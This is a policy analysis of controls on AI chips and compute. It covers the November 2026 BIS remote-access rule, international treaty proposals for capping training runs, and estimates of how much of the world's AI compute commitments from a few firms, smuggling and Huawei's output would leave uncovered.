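The Biden administration's last attempt, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, was much broader. It would have required licences for some trained models and for advanced chips worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

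In January 2026 BIS set conditions for selling certain chips to China. Applicants must list remote users from China and seven other places, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment. The same month, the US House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to cloud computing, Introl reports. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* described reopening chip sales while tightening limits on renting chips as sending mixed signals.

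### The rule of November 2026

BIS finally regulated remote access in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). It is an interim final rule, which means that it took effect before the public could comment. BIS relied on the 2018 act to skip the usual notice, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, and is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Unusually, BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release, credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.)

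The rule regulates the supply of chips to data centres that rent out compute, without declaring that the renting itself is an export. Under its new section 744.24, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier has "knowledge" that the centre will provide a significant amount of compute to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in one of the more than 20 countries under an American arms embargo, including China.

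In American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it from a company's deliberate failure to look. A chip seller therefore cannot protect itself by asking no questions. BIS expects exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence" on who directly or indirectly owns their customers. But a seller that makes proper checks and is still deceived may not have had the knowledge that triggers the licence requirement.

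A significant amount means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of a chip's power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, explains that the threshold applies to one data centre or to several "linked" ones. Data centres are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance work and copy data as a single whole. Without this provision, a provider could keep each data centre just under the threshold and connect them. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

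The duty also continues after the sale. Suppose a data centre company in Japan buys 5,000 H100 chips to serve European customers, and two years later wants to rent 1,000 of them to the Singapore branch of a Chinese company. Those 1,000 chips total about 15.8 million TPP, so the change of use would need a licence. The data centre's owner or operator would have to apply, even if it had bought the chips second-hand and never dealt with Nvidia. The control also covers chips inside a foreign-made server, although export law often disregards a small share of American content in a foreign product.

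Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they face "future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster adds that the rule's claims about whether some of these earlier arrangements were ever legal are contestable. BIS will decide applications case by case, so a Chinese company may still be able to rent a large cluster with American permission.

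BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it considers them less of a security threat. A provider that relies on the exemption has to know what its customer is running as well as who owns the customer, so the exemption makes the provider a verifier in Heim and colleagues' terms.

BIS also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter files reports, which Stan describes as monthly. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian neocloud would need for the same chips. A law is attractive to American competitors because it treats them equally,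 but this rule does not give foreign competitors the same treatment.

| | Egan and Heim's scheme | Commerce's cloud proposal | BIS's remote-access control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Research proposal, 2023 | Proposed January 2024, apparently never binding | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| Who has the duty | American compute providers | American cloud providers, who must also police foreign resellers | Chip suppliers, and data-centre owners and operators worldwide |
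| Customers covered | All nationalities | Foreign customers | Companies based in, or with an ultimate parent in, Macau or an arms-embargoed country |
| Trigger | Total operations used | Opening an account; training certain large models | Access to more than 12,000,000 TPP |
| Main duty | Identify, monitor, report and, where the law says so, refuse | Identify customers, report training runs, obey orders to cut off users | Get a licence before supplying |

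### What 12,000,000 TPP can do

TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is a little over 15,800, and about 760 of them reach the threshold of 12,000,000. A B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 would be enough. At the B200's rating, INF Tech's 2,300 chips in Indonesia would total nearly seven times the threshold.

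At 16 bits, 12,000,000 TPP equals 7.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that a training run achieves 40% of this, or 3 × 10<sup>17</sup>. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds. The calculation is then:

3 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second × 7.8 × 10<sup>6</sup> seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

Biden's 2023 order required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which is about 43 times as much. A customer who stayed exactly at the BIS threshold would need more than ten years to reach that total, or more than five if it trained with 8-bit numbers. Aguirre's proposed ceiling of 10<sup>27</sup> would take ten times as long to reach.

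BIS has therefore set its threshold far below what a frontier training run needs, which makes it quite difficult to evade by splitting the run across data centres. To reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days without crossing the threshold anywhere, a developer would need 43 separate data centres. These would have to exchange data constantly during a single training run, so they would probably count as linked. The low threshold also covers some of the clusters that companies use to run finished models, which BIS says it wants to limit too.

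A universal ceiling would need a different measure. TPP measures how much computing power a customer has at one moment, not how long the customer keeps it. A company could rent 700 H100s for years without reaching the threshold, while another that rented 800 for an afternoon would exceed it. A limit on the size of a training run requires a running total, such as Egan and Heim's count of chip-hours. BIS's threshold works for its present purpose because the aim is to keep large clusters from particular companies, whatever the companies do with them.

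### Making chip factories ask who the designer is

A compute provider can at least see who its customer is. A chip factory receives a design from a company that may be acting for someone else, and may not be able to tell whether the finished chip will end up in a phone or an AI data centre. BIS addressed this problem in January 2025, after chips that TSMC had made for another customer turned up in Huawei's AI hardware. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) presents the new measures as help for factories and packaging companies that want to comply.

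Under the rule, BIS presumes that certain advanced logic chips are controlled AI chips designed or marketed for data centres, and a factory or packager that wants to export one without the corresponding licence has the burden of overcoming that presumption. An April 2026 amendment (BIS, 2026) lists three ways to do so: relying on a BIS-approved designer, a BIS-approved packaging company, or a designer that meets the criteria for "authorised" status. Companies seeking approval apply to a committee of government officials.

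This gives an honest but unknown designer a reason to identify itself, since its orders will be troublesome for a factory until it does. It also means BIS doesn't have to prove what each chip is for. The drawback is that legitimate designers of chips unrelated to AI may have to wait for paperwork.

The November 2026 rule removes some of the ways to overcome the presumption for designers in places that need a licence for AI chips. Those places now include the five newly listed countries as well as China. Morrison Foerster notes that the location of the designer's ultimate parent can also matter. A Chinese-owned designer would therefore gain little by opening an office in Singapore and ordering from TSMC through it.

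A government could apply the same method to a universal ceiling. It would presume that every advanced chip was meant for large-scale AI unless a known designer accounted for it, and require that designer to impose the ceiling on its buyers. TSMC would then have legal grounds to refuse a designer that did not cooperate. The lack of such grounds was one of the weak points in an arrangement built on promises.

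### What the law cannot reach

American law has less power over chips that are already abroad. BIS can fine an American exporter, but a foreign data centre with no American staff or property may be hard to punish. The main threat against it is the loss of future chips, which is also Nvidia's main threat against its customers. The government's threat is stronger because it can stop sales by Nvidia, AMD and every other supplier of controlled chips at once. But an owner who can buy Chinese chips next time still has little to fear.

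BIS tries to make up for this by pressuring governments. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the American export system. A foreign government might then help enforce a rule it never agreed to, or look for suppliers outside American control. Egan and Heim warned in 2023 that American action alone could drive customers towards countries with looser rules, and recommended an international body to align standards, modelled on the one that coordinates rules against money laundering.

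The controls also cover only compute, which leaves other routes to AI open. When Commerce proposed its cloud rule in 2024, Jordan Schneider, the editor of ChinaTalk, pointed out in Welch's article that Chinese companies could build on openly published Western models. He added that no American policy stopped OpenAI or Google from selling access to their closed models in China. These routes are less of a problem for a universal ceiling, provided that the ceiling stops dangerous models from being trained.

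A bigger problem is that the present law does not restrict American developers. The 2024 proposal exempted American customers with only American owners, and the 2026 rule covers companies from embargoed countries. Under either, OpenAI can rent as many chips as it can pay for. Congress could extend KYC duties and a ceiling to American companies, and the system BIS has built would make this easier. But this would restrain the country's own leading firms while companies elsewhere remained free to continue.

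The government could also change its mind. The AI Diffusion Rule came closer than any other American measure to worldwide licensing of AI chips, and the next administration abandoned it within four months. Under a case-by-case licensing system, officials can also weaken a strict rule less visibly, by leaving it in place and approving exceptions one at a time.

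## The case that states have to agree

A country can use national law to hold its own companies to a limit, but not to find out what its rivals are doing. Supporters of a treaty regard this as the main problem. They think no government will hold back its leading AI developers for long if it suspects that another country is not doing the same, and neither Nvidia's contracts nor an American regulation can remove that suspicion.

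The most detailed proposal comes from people who fear superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans at every mental task. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. If they are right, a limit that binds most developers fails as soon as any other developer builds it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that the United States might gain about six months by stopping alone before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China also stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they expect the next country would catch up within a couple of years.

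Like Yudkowsky and Soares, Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They argue that a 10% chance of extinction would be enough to justify a halt, and that a halt would also reduce other dangers, such as mass unemployment and the use of AI to make weapons. They concede that governments do not yet want a halt.

### A draft treaty

Yudkowsky and Soares published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* to accompany their book, and Scher and colleagues released a revised version in November 2025. Both would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's ceiling. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a facility that inspectors could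 enter. The threshold in BIS's remote-access rule is about 47 times higher.

With a ceiling this low, small numbers of untracked chips matter much more. A regime built on Aguirre's ceiling could still work if it lost track of a few thousand chips, but by Scher and colleagues' figures, 1,000 H100s would break the treaty's ceiling in less than 12 days. They therefore want governments to find the chips companies have already sold as well as track new ones, and they argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total. The treaty gives its members 120 days to find and register every group of chips above the threshold. That looks optimistic, because the same researchers' timetable allows two years for groups of 16 to 100 chips.

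The treaty also bans some research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, in a little over six years, a system that takes 10<sup>27</sup> operations today would take 10<sup>24</sup>. A chip supplier cannot stop people from inventing better algorithms, so the research ban needs governments even if every supplier cooperates.

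The draft treaty concentrates on training because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think that running the models of the time could contribute much to building superintelligence. That assumption is now dated because models have become far more capable. A treaty signed now would probably also have to restrict how companies run models, which Scher and colleagues expect to be harder to verify.

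### The chip-production article

Under Article VI of the treaty, monitors would track every new AI chip from the factory until its installation in a registered data centre. They would also monitor the makers of memory and processors, and the companies that test, package and assemble the parts. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

The treaty would presume approval for AI chip sales to buyers in member countries and require only that the treaty body track them. It would presume refusal for sales to buyers anywhere else. The rules for chipmaking machines are stricter. Even a sale between members would have no presumption of approval, and in the November version it would need the consent of every country on the treaty's executive council.

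The notes on this article in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explain the difference. An AI chip is useful for only a few years, so a mistaken sale does limited damage. A chipmaking machine can produce chips for many years, and the worry is that a country might join the treaty, buy the machines, build up its own chip industry and then leave.

ASML would therefore need political approval for sales that are routine today, including sales to TSMC. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, although Scher and colleagues expect it to admit countries with particular influence over AI. Until it did, the Netherlands and Taiwan would have no vote on the business of their most important companies. The book's draft proposed a 15-member council instead, with ten members elected from different parts of the world.

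The November version also allows the council to cap the world's annual output of AI chips. Members could replace old chips and expand a little, but could not stockpile enough to race ahead after leaving the agreement. If monitoring failed altogether, Scher and colleagues would consider banning the production of new AI chips.

### Two other designs

The "Compute Pause Button" of Al Ramiah and colleagues relies more heavily on quotas. Governments would agree on how many advanced chips each country could make and would license the manufacturers. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare these limits with the American quotas for controlled drugs, which officials set each year according to legitimate demand. They also want chips that stop, or slow down sharply, after a set amount of computation unless the owner obtains a new licence. Regulators could then limit the use of chips that have already been sold,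 which a supplier cannot do by refusing to sell.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) instead wants frontier development to continue under supervision, and proposes four institutions: national regulation, an international agency to set standards and check compliance, a "Secure Chips Agreement", and a joint AI project run by the United States, its allies and their companies. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which restricts the export of nuclear material to countries that do not accept those inspections. Under the Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import large quantities of the newest AI chips only if the proposed AI agency had found that the country followed the standards.

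| | Scher and colleagues | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Halt progress towards superintelligence | Stop training above a danger threshold | Supervise frontier training |
| Training limit | 10<sup>24</sup> operations | A threshold that regulators revise | No fixed ceiling; extra checks from about 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Limit on chip output | Optional annual cap | National quotas | None |
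| Who can buy new chips | Buyers in member countries | Approved buyers, up to a quota | Buyers in countries that meet the agency's standards |
| Who runs it | A council that starts with the United States and China | A global body, perhaps under the G7, OECD or UN | An agency that probably starts without China |

The last row matters most for how many governments have to agree. Belfield's plan needs only the few that control the supply chain, which are already American partners. That makes the plan easier to start, but it gives China no assurance that American developers are holding back, and Belfield does not intend them to hold back.

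### What companies would still have to do

All three plans leave most of the daily work to companies. Scher and colleagues want chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, to hand over several years of sales records so officials can trace old chips. Data-centre operators would declare what their chips were doing, and inspectors could rerun some of those jobs to check the declarations. Companies could keep their chips, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a monitored building and use it remotely.

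Al Ramiah and colleagues would require manufacturers to log every batch of wafers and compute providers to carry out know-your-customer checks. Belfield thinks a basic chip register could begin with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The last recorded holder of a missing chip would be responsible for its disappearance, which would give each company a reason to check the next buyer.

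These duties look much like the terms of a voluntary commitment, except that a company's records would go to officials from rival countries and its board could not end the arrangement.

### Chips as a reason to join

A government that doesn't fear superintelligence might still join to get chips. Belfield argues that the threat of losing future supply would work on countries much as it does on Nvidia's customers, because chips become outdated too quickly to stockpile. Belfield also expects members to insist on the rule for their own protection, because they would not want to supply a "compute haven" that attracted developers by having no rules, as a tax haven attracts money.

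MIRI offers further inducements in a reply to the worry that countries would stay out. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters, and poorer ones would get technical help. Non-members could face import bans on their AI services. Under Article VI they would also need authorisation to buy ordinary advanced chips, which the draft defines broadly enough to include those made with processes far older than the ones used for AI chips. For most countries, losing a secure supply of chips for phones and cars would probably hurt more than losing AI chips.

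The draft weakens its own incentive for countries to join by letting companies in non-member countries rent AI chips inside member countries, as long as inspectors monitor the use. A government that mainly wants AI services for its economy could get much of what it needs this way without joining. The treaty's drafters say members could close this route if necessary.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that chips will remain such a strong inducement. It notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek produced a competitive model at far lower cost than its American rivals, partly through better memory management, and that smugglers supply some of the restricted chips. It accepts, however, that the controls have limited Chinese companies' computing resources. Chip access should therefore appeal most to countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab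 Emirates, which Belfield describes as large importers. It would appeal least to China, which has its own chip industry, yet Scher and colleagues' proposal requires China's participation.

### What the argument says only states can do

The case for a treaty is that companies acting on their own cannot inspect a site without its owner's consent, punish serious evasion, bind companies that never signed, or convince rival governments that restraint is mutual.

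Nvidia can send inspectors to its customers because the customers want more chips. A military data centre, or a company that has all the chips it needs, can turn the inspectors away. Under the book's draft treaty, a country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of a majority vote by the council, and none of the big powers would have a veto. That is too little time to empty a large data centre, although the operator might be able to delete some records.

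But governments take a long time to grant such rights. Belfield notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency was thirteen years old before countries agreed on its model for inspections, and that Soviet objections to on-site visits held up arms control for much of the Cold War. Technology may not make this quicker. Ansari (2026) assessed 20 ways of monitoring or controlling chips in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and found that those a treaty needs most are the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Chipmaking may not stay concentrated for much longer than that. Scher and colleagues would therefore begin with human inspectors, cameras and power measurements, and switch off any chips that these could not verify.

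The most a supplier can do to punish a customer is stop supplying it, but states can fine and imprison people, impose sanctions and seize equipment. The draft treaty would also allow members to sabotage a forbidden project or, as a last resort, bomb it.

But states cheat too, and punishment does not always stop them. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Scher and colleagues would require a country leaving their treaty to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines, but a government determined to build superintelligence would have good reason to refuse. The power to attack also creates a danger that company commitments do not, since a mistaken suspicion about a data centre could start a war. The treaty's supporters accept this risk because they think superintelligence would be worse. Readers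 who consider superintelligence less dangerous will probably find this the hardest part of the plan to accept.

A voluntary commitment covers only the companies that make it. States that join a treaty would pass laws covering every company on their territory, and MIRI says those laws would also bar their citizens and companies from helping with banned research abroad.

American law already reaches many foreign companies without a treaty, through the Foreign Direct Product Rule. A treaty would depend on the same suppliers, because its main hold over a company in a non-member country is that TSMC and ASML would refuse to serve it. According to MIRI's *Summary*, members would only have to "assist, or not impede" reasonable efforts to enforce the ban on outsiders. But a treaty would also cover China's own suppliers. Nvidia cannot make Huawei disclose its sales, and BIS would have great difficulty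 forcing it to, but the Chinese government could order it to.

Scher and colleagues reject a voluntary register of chips because each side would assume that the other was hiding some. Honest records from American companies would not solve this, because China would have little reason to trust companies that answer to Washington, and the United States would have just as little reason to trust Huawei's records. Each government would want its own inspectors in the other's data centres, and only the two governments can arrange that.

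Inspectors could not prove that nothing was hidden. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China, and 1,000 would be enough to break the treaty's ceiling quickly. Ansari argues that the standard should be to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors try to do, because nobody can make tampering impossible. That standard might be enough for two governments that both want the treaty to last, but probably not for two that each expect the other to cheat.

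Of the four claims, mutual assurance is the strongest argument for a treaty. A national regulator can already inspect, punish and bind unwilling companies at home, so the United States could limit its own developers by law. But it needs an agreement if it will accept a limit only if China does the same.

### Starting with the companies

Some supporters of a treaty want companies to act first. In Belfield's plan, developers would begin by notifying their governments of large training runs, while suppliers would give each advanced chip an identity number and report who bought it. Later, auditors would check the records and designers would add security features to the chips. Governments would refuse chips to countries outside the agency only in the last phase. Belfield is encouraged that the nuclear agency existed for a decade before the nuclear treaty and at first supervised only research reactors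 and small power plants.

Al Ramiah and colleagues also see a place for voluntary customer checks early on, but insist that voluntary measures will not be enough because the incentives to break them are too strong. Scher and colleagues outline a path that starts with governments. American and Chinese leaders would make a joint declaration, then exchange confidential information about their data centres and warn each other of large training runs. They would test ways of verifying limits before the treaty took effect. Meanwhile, compute providers could improve their monitoring and engineers could work on chips that report their location.

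Early action by companies could make a treaty easier to reach. Inspectors will find it much harder to trace chips sold without proper records, and there are more of these chips every year. Companies that already bear the cost of a limit may also want their foreign rivals to bear it.

They may also lobby to have the limit removed. MIRI expects that companies losing business to less careful foreign rivals will press their governments to stay out of the treaty. Belfield notes that American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because they feared losing trade secrets. Gene-synthesis companies had been voluntarily screening orders for 15 years before the White House acted in 2024. Their screening did not quickly lead to a law, though this doesn't prove that it delayed one.

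The first steps in Belfield's proposal have proved easy to undo. The paper, written in September 2024, treated American reporting rules for large training runs as a foundation, but President Trump revoked the executive order behind them four months later.

The effect probably depends on what the companies do first. Treaty inspectors could use a register of chips even if the companies had set it up for their own purposes. A promise alone to respect a ceiling would give inspectors no records to check, and governments might use it to claim that the problem was under control. Suppliers could reduce that risk by sharing their registers with several governments from the start, instead of keeping their rules private, as Nvidia did with its 51% condition.

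## How much computing power committed firms would cover

Supporters of company commitments and supporters of a treaty disagree partly about how much computing power commitments from a few firms would leave uncovered. Estimates of chip sales are now good enough to calculate this roughly.

### Counting each chip once

Coverage is the share of the world's AI compute that is subject to a regime's rules in practice. For a regime built on company commitments, it can be written as:

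Coverage = (compute that committed firms make or host − diverted compute) ÷ world compute

A chipmaker's commitment covers only the chips it sold on terms that include the limit. Nvidia cannot add a condition to a chip it sold in 2024, so that chip counts toward the total only if the company now running it has made its own commitment. Diverted chips do not count because their holders never agreed to any terms.

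A chip made by one committed firm and hosted by another counts only once towards the total, so market shares at different stages of the supply chain should not be added together. TSMC's share of advanced fabrication, Nvidia's share of data-centre GPUs and the three big clouds' share of spending add up to about 250%, because one Nvidia chip in a Microsoft data centre is counted in all three.

If Nvidia had designed 65% of the world's AI compute and the committed hosts held 71%, together they would cover between 71% and 100% of it. Coverage would be 71% if the hosts held every Nvidia chip, and 100% if they held all the compute that Nvidia had not designed. The real figure would be near the top of that range because Google and Amazon have mostly kept the chips they design in their own data centres.

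### What 90% leaves outside

Analysts compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e). They divide a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100, then multiply by the number of chips, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains. Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, and about 16 million of those were running, according to the Epoch AI essay *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*.

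At 90% coverage, 2 million of the 20 million would be outside. An H100 working at 40% of its peak performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 3.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> in 90 days. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations therefore needs about 32,000 chips for 90 days, and:

2,000,000 ÷ 32,000 ≈ 62 runs at the same time

That is about 250 runs a year. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the same chips could support 12 runs of that size at once.

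| Ceiling, in operations | H100s needed for 90 days | Runs at once on 2 million H100e | Coverage that leaves less than one run outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> (Scher and colleagues) | 320 | About 6,200 | 99.998% |
| 10<sup>26</sup> (Biden's reporting threshold) | 32,000 | About 62 | 99.84% |
| 10<sup>27</sup> (Aguirre) | 320,000 | About 6 | 98.4% |

The last column is stricter than a regime would need in practice, because it assumes that one developer could gather every chip the committed firms don't cover. But it shows why commitments from firms with 90% of the market can still be a poor safeguard.

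The same percentage of coverage also leaves more computing power outside as the world's stock grows. The stock tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, which means designers added about 13 million H100e that year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that quarterly additions have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, designers would add about 33 million H100e in 2026, bringing the total to about 53 million. Coverage of 90% would then leave 5.3 million outside, enough for about 165 runs at once. Keeping the amount outside at 2 million would require 96% coverage.

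### Where the missing compute is

If only chip designers make commitments, the largest gap is the chips they have already sold. Hosts could close most of that gap with commitments of their own. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the stock at the end of 2025, and that everyone else owned about 5.8 million H100e. The estimate starts from the designers' revenue and uses company disclosures and analysts' figures to assign the chips to owners. Most of the 90% intervals for chip sales extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The old chips will shrink as a share of the total but stay in service for several years, and a commitment that covered only new sales would leave them uncovered until they wore out.

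A scheme that applies only to compute providers would miss private data centres. The essay *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* subtracts sales to companies that do not rent their chips out from the 20 million H100e, which leaves about 9 million available to rent. That is meant as an upper bound, so at least 11 million are not for rent. Google and Meta use many of these to select advertisements and videos. Frontier developers have a smaller share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives 1.6 million H100e for Google DeepMind, 1.0 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in December 2025. The first two figures are very uncertain (DeepMind's range is 1.0 to 2.5 million) because Google and Meta do not disclose how they divide their chips among their businesses.

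Nobody seems to have counted the neoclouds' compute separately, but it is at most about 4 million H100e. Owners outside the five largest had 5.8 million H100e, of which Chinese companies had acquired about 1.2 million legally or from domestic factories, and SpaceXAI had about 0.6 million. The remaining 4 million or so also includes compute owned by universities, governments and ordinary companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* puts a significant minority of the world's compute under "Other" without a breakdown. Some neocloud compute would be covered anyway, because Microsoft rents it and then rents it out to its own customers.

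The best estimate of diverted chips comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which puts the amount smuggled to China by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3% of the world's stock and perhaps a third of China's. The researchers made two estimates and blended them:

- Indictments and press investigations allege the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100e. The researchers discounted these allegations for error, then scaled them up on the assumption that between 10% and 80% of diversion comes to light. This gave a median of 530,000.
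- Reporters have also counted sellers of smuggled chips inside China. Multiplying a plausible number of sellers by a plausible volume for each, and adding something for buyers who avoid dealers, gave a median of 700,000.

The agreement between the two is somewhat reassuring, although a few reported cases appear in both. Earlier estimates were lower. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the 2024 total at 140,000 chips, and an analyst at ChinaTalk extended that to 452,000 H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate is higher mostly because it assumes smugglers carried more of the newest and fastest chips. The three estimates are also related, since ChinaTalk's builds on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used the CNAS method to count sellers.

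Customs records provide a separate check on the smuggling estimates. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. The largest American indictment concerns servers worth $2.5 billion, or about 141,000 H100e. At the same price per H100e, the $3.2 billion discrepancy would be about 180,000 H100e, which is well within those estimates.

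These numbers describe smuggling around a ban on one country. Under a universal ceiling, a Chinese company that planned to stay below the limit could buy openly, but anyone in any country who planned to exceed it would have a reason to smuggle.

The last gap is Chinese production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100e, against 23 million for Nvidia. The supply of high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's output more than SMIC's capacity to make processors does, so the estimate adds up the chips that each source of memory could support. About 750,000 of the chips use slower memory that China makes in quantity. Another 430,000 depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, 240,000 on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and 80,000 on newly smuggled supplies. Even at the high end of the estimate, Huawei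 reaches only 6% of Nvidia's output, or about 1.4 million H100e. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, puts the share at 4% for 2026 and 2% for 2027 on assumptions favourable to Huawei.

Including other Chinese chip designers would raise these figures somewhat. But measuring in H100-equivalents overstates Huawei's computing power, because its software gets less out of each chip than Nvidia's does.

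The memory shortage suggests a benefit that the coverage formula doesn't count. When Samsung and SK Hynix refuse to supply Huawei, they reduce the output of a company that has made no commitment. Epoch AI thinks that Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. But if Nvidia's output grew 2.5-fold a year, 1% of it in 2028 would be 1.4 million H100e, well above what Huawei will make in 2026.

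| Gap | Central estimate, H100e | Range | 10<sup>26</sup> runs at once, if pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold by end of 2025, outside the five largest owners | 5.8 million | Roughly 1.5 times either way | 180 |
| Chips not for rent, end of 2025 | 11 million | At least this | 340 |
| Neoclouds and other small owners, end of 2025 | 4 million | At most this | 125 |
| Chips smuggled to China by end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 20 |
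| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 | Up to about 1.4 million | 27 |

The rows overlap, so they have no meaningful total. A smuggled chip may also be one that a neocloud bought, for example.

### How much one actor could gather

Two million chips spread across ten thousand server rooms could not do much large-scale training, because the chips in a large training run need very fast connections to each other. The number of runs in the table is therefore a maximum, and the largest single holding outside the regime may be a better guide to the danger.

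Smuggled chips are mostly scattered. CNAS (2025) found that server listings on Chinese online marketplaces averaged about 1,200 chips when sellers stated their stock. A buyer would have to buy all the stock in about 27 such listings to get 32,000 chips. One vendor told *The New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. A start-up would probably struggle to assemble a large cluster this way without attracting attention.

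A few suspected schemes are much larger. According to Epoch AI, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000, mostly from the newer Blackwell generation, equal about 111,000 H100e. A single buyer with all of them could do three runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations at once. Nobody has shown that a single buyer has them or that they reached China.

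China's own largest sites are in a similar range. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's current largest AI data centre. Epoch AI reports that the largest had a capacity of 300,000 H100e in June 2025, and that the record has been doubling every seven months. At that pace, the record would be about 1.6 million H100e by November 2026, which would put Horinger at about 110,000.

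Computing power is most concentrated in American companies. If Meta had stayed out of a commitment in December 2025, its AI lab alone could have carried out about 30 runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations at once, or three of 10<sup>27</sup>. OpenAI had even more computing power, equivalent to 1.7 million H100 chips, but it rents nearly all of it and would lose access if its hosts enforced the limit.

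The answer depends heavily on the ceiling. Dozens of companies could probably gather 320 chips, enough to exceed the draft treaty's limit in 90 days. At a ceiling of 10<sup>26</sup>, the candidates are large developers, big neoclouds, governments and perhaps the best-organised smuggling networks. At 10<sup>27</sup>, a developer would need about 320,000 H100e for three months. Outside the leading American companies, only China seems to have close to that many, and its government would have to pool chips that now belong to many owners.

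### How coverage decays

A commitment that works on the day companies sign it will cover less of the danger each year, even if nobody breaks it.

Faster chips make small leaks more serious. The average Nvidia chip in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate is worth nearly four H100s, so a smuggler needs about 8,200 of them to supply a run that once took 32,000 H100s. Counting arithmetic speed alone also understates the improvement. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, compares a 4.6-fold rise in capacity for running AI agents, which also depends on memory and communication between chips, with a 2.6-fold rise in computing capacity over the same period. A regime that rationed chips by arithmetic speed would let the number of agents grow faster than the computing capacity it recorded.

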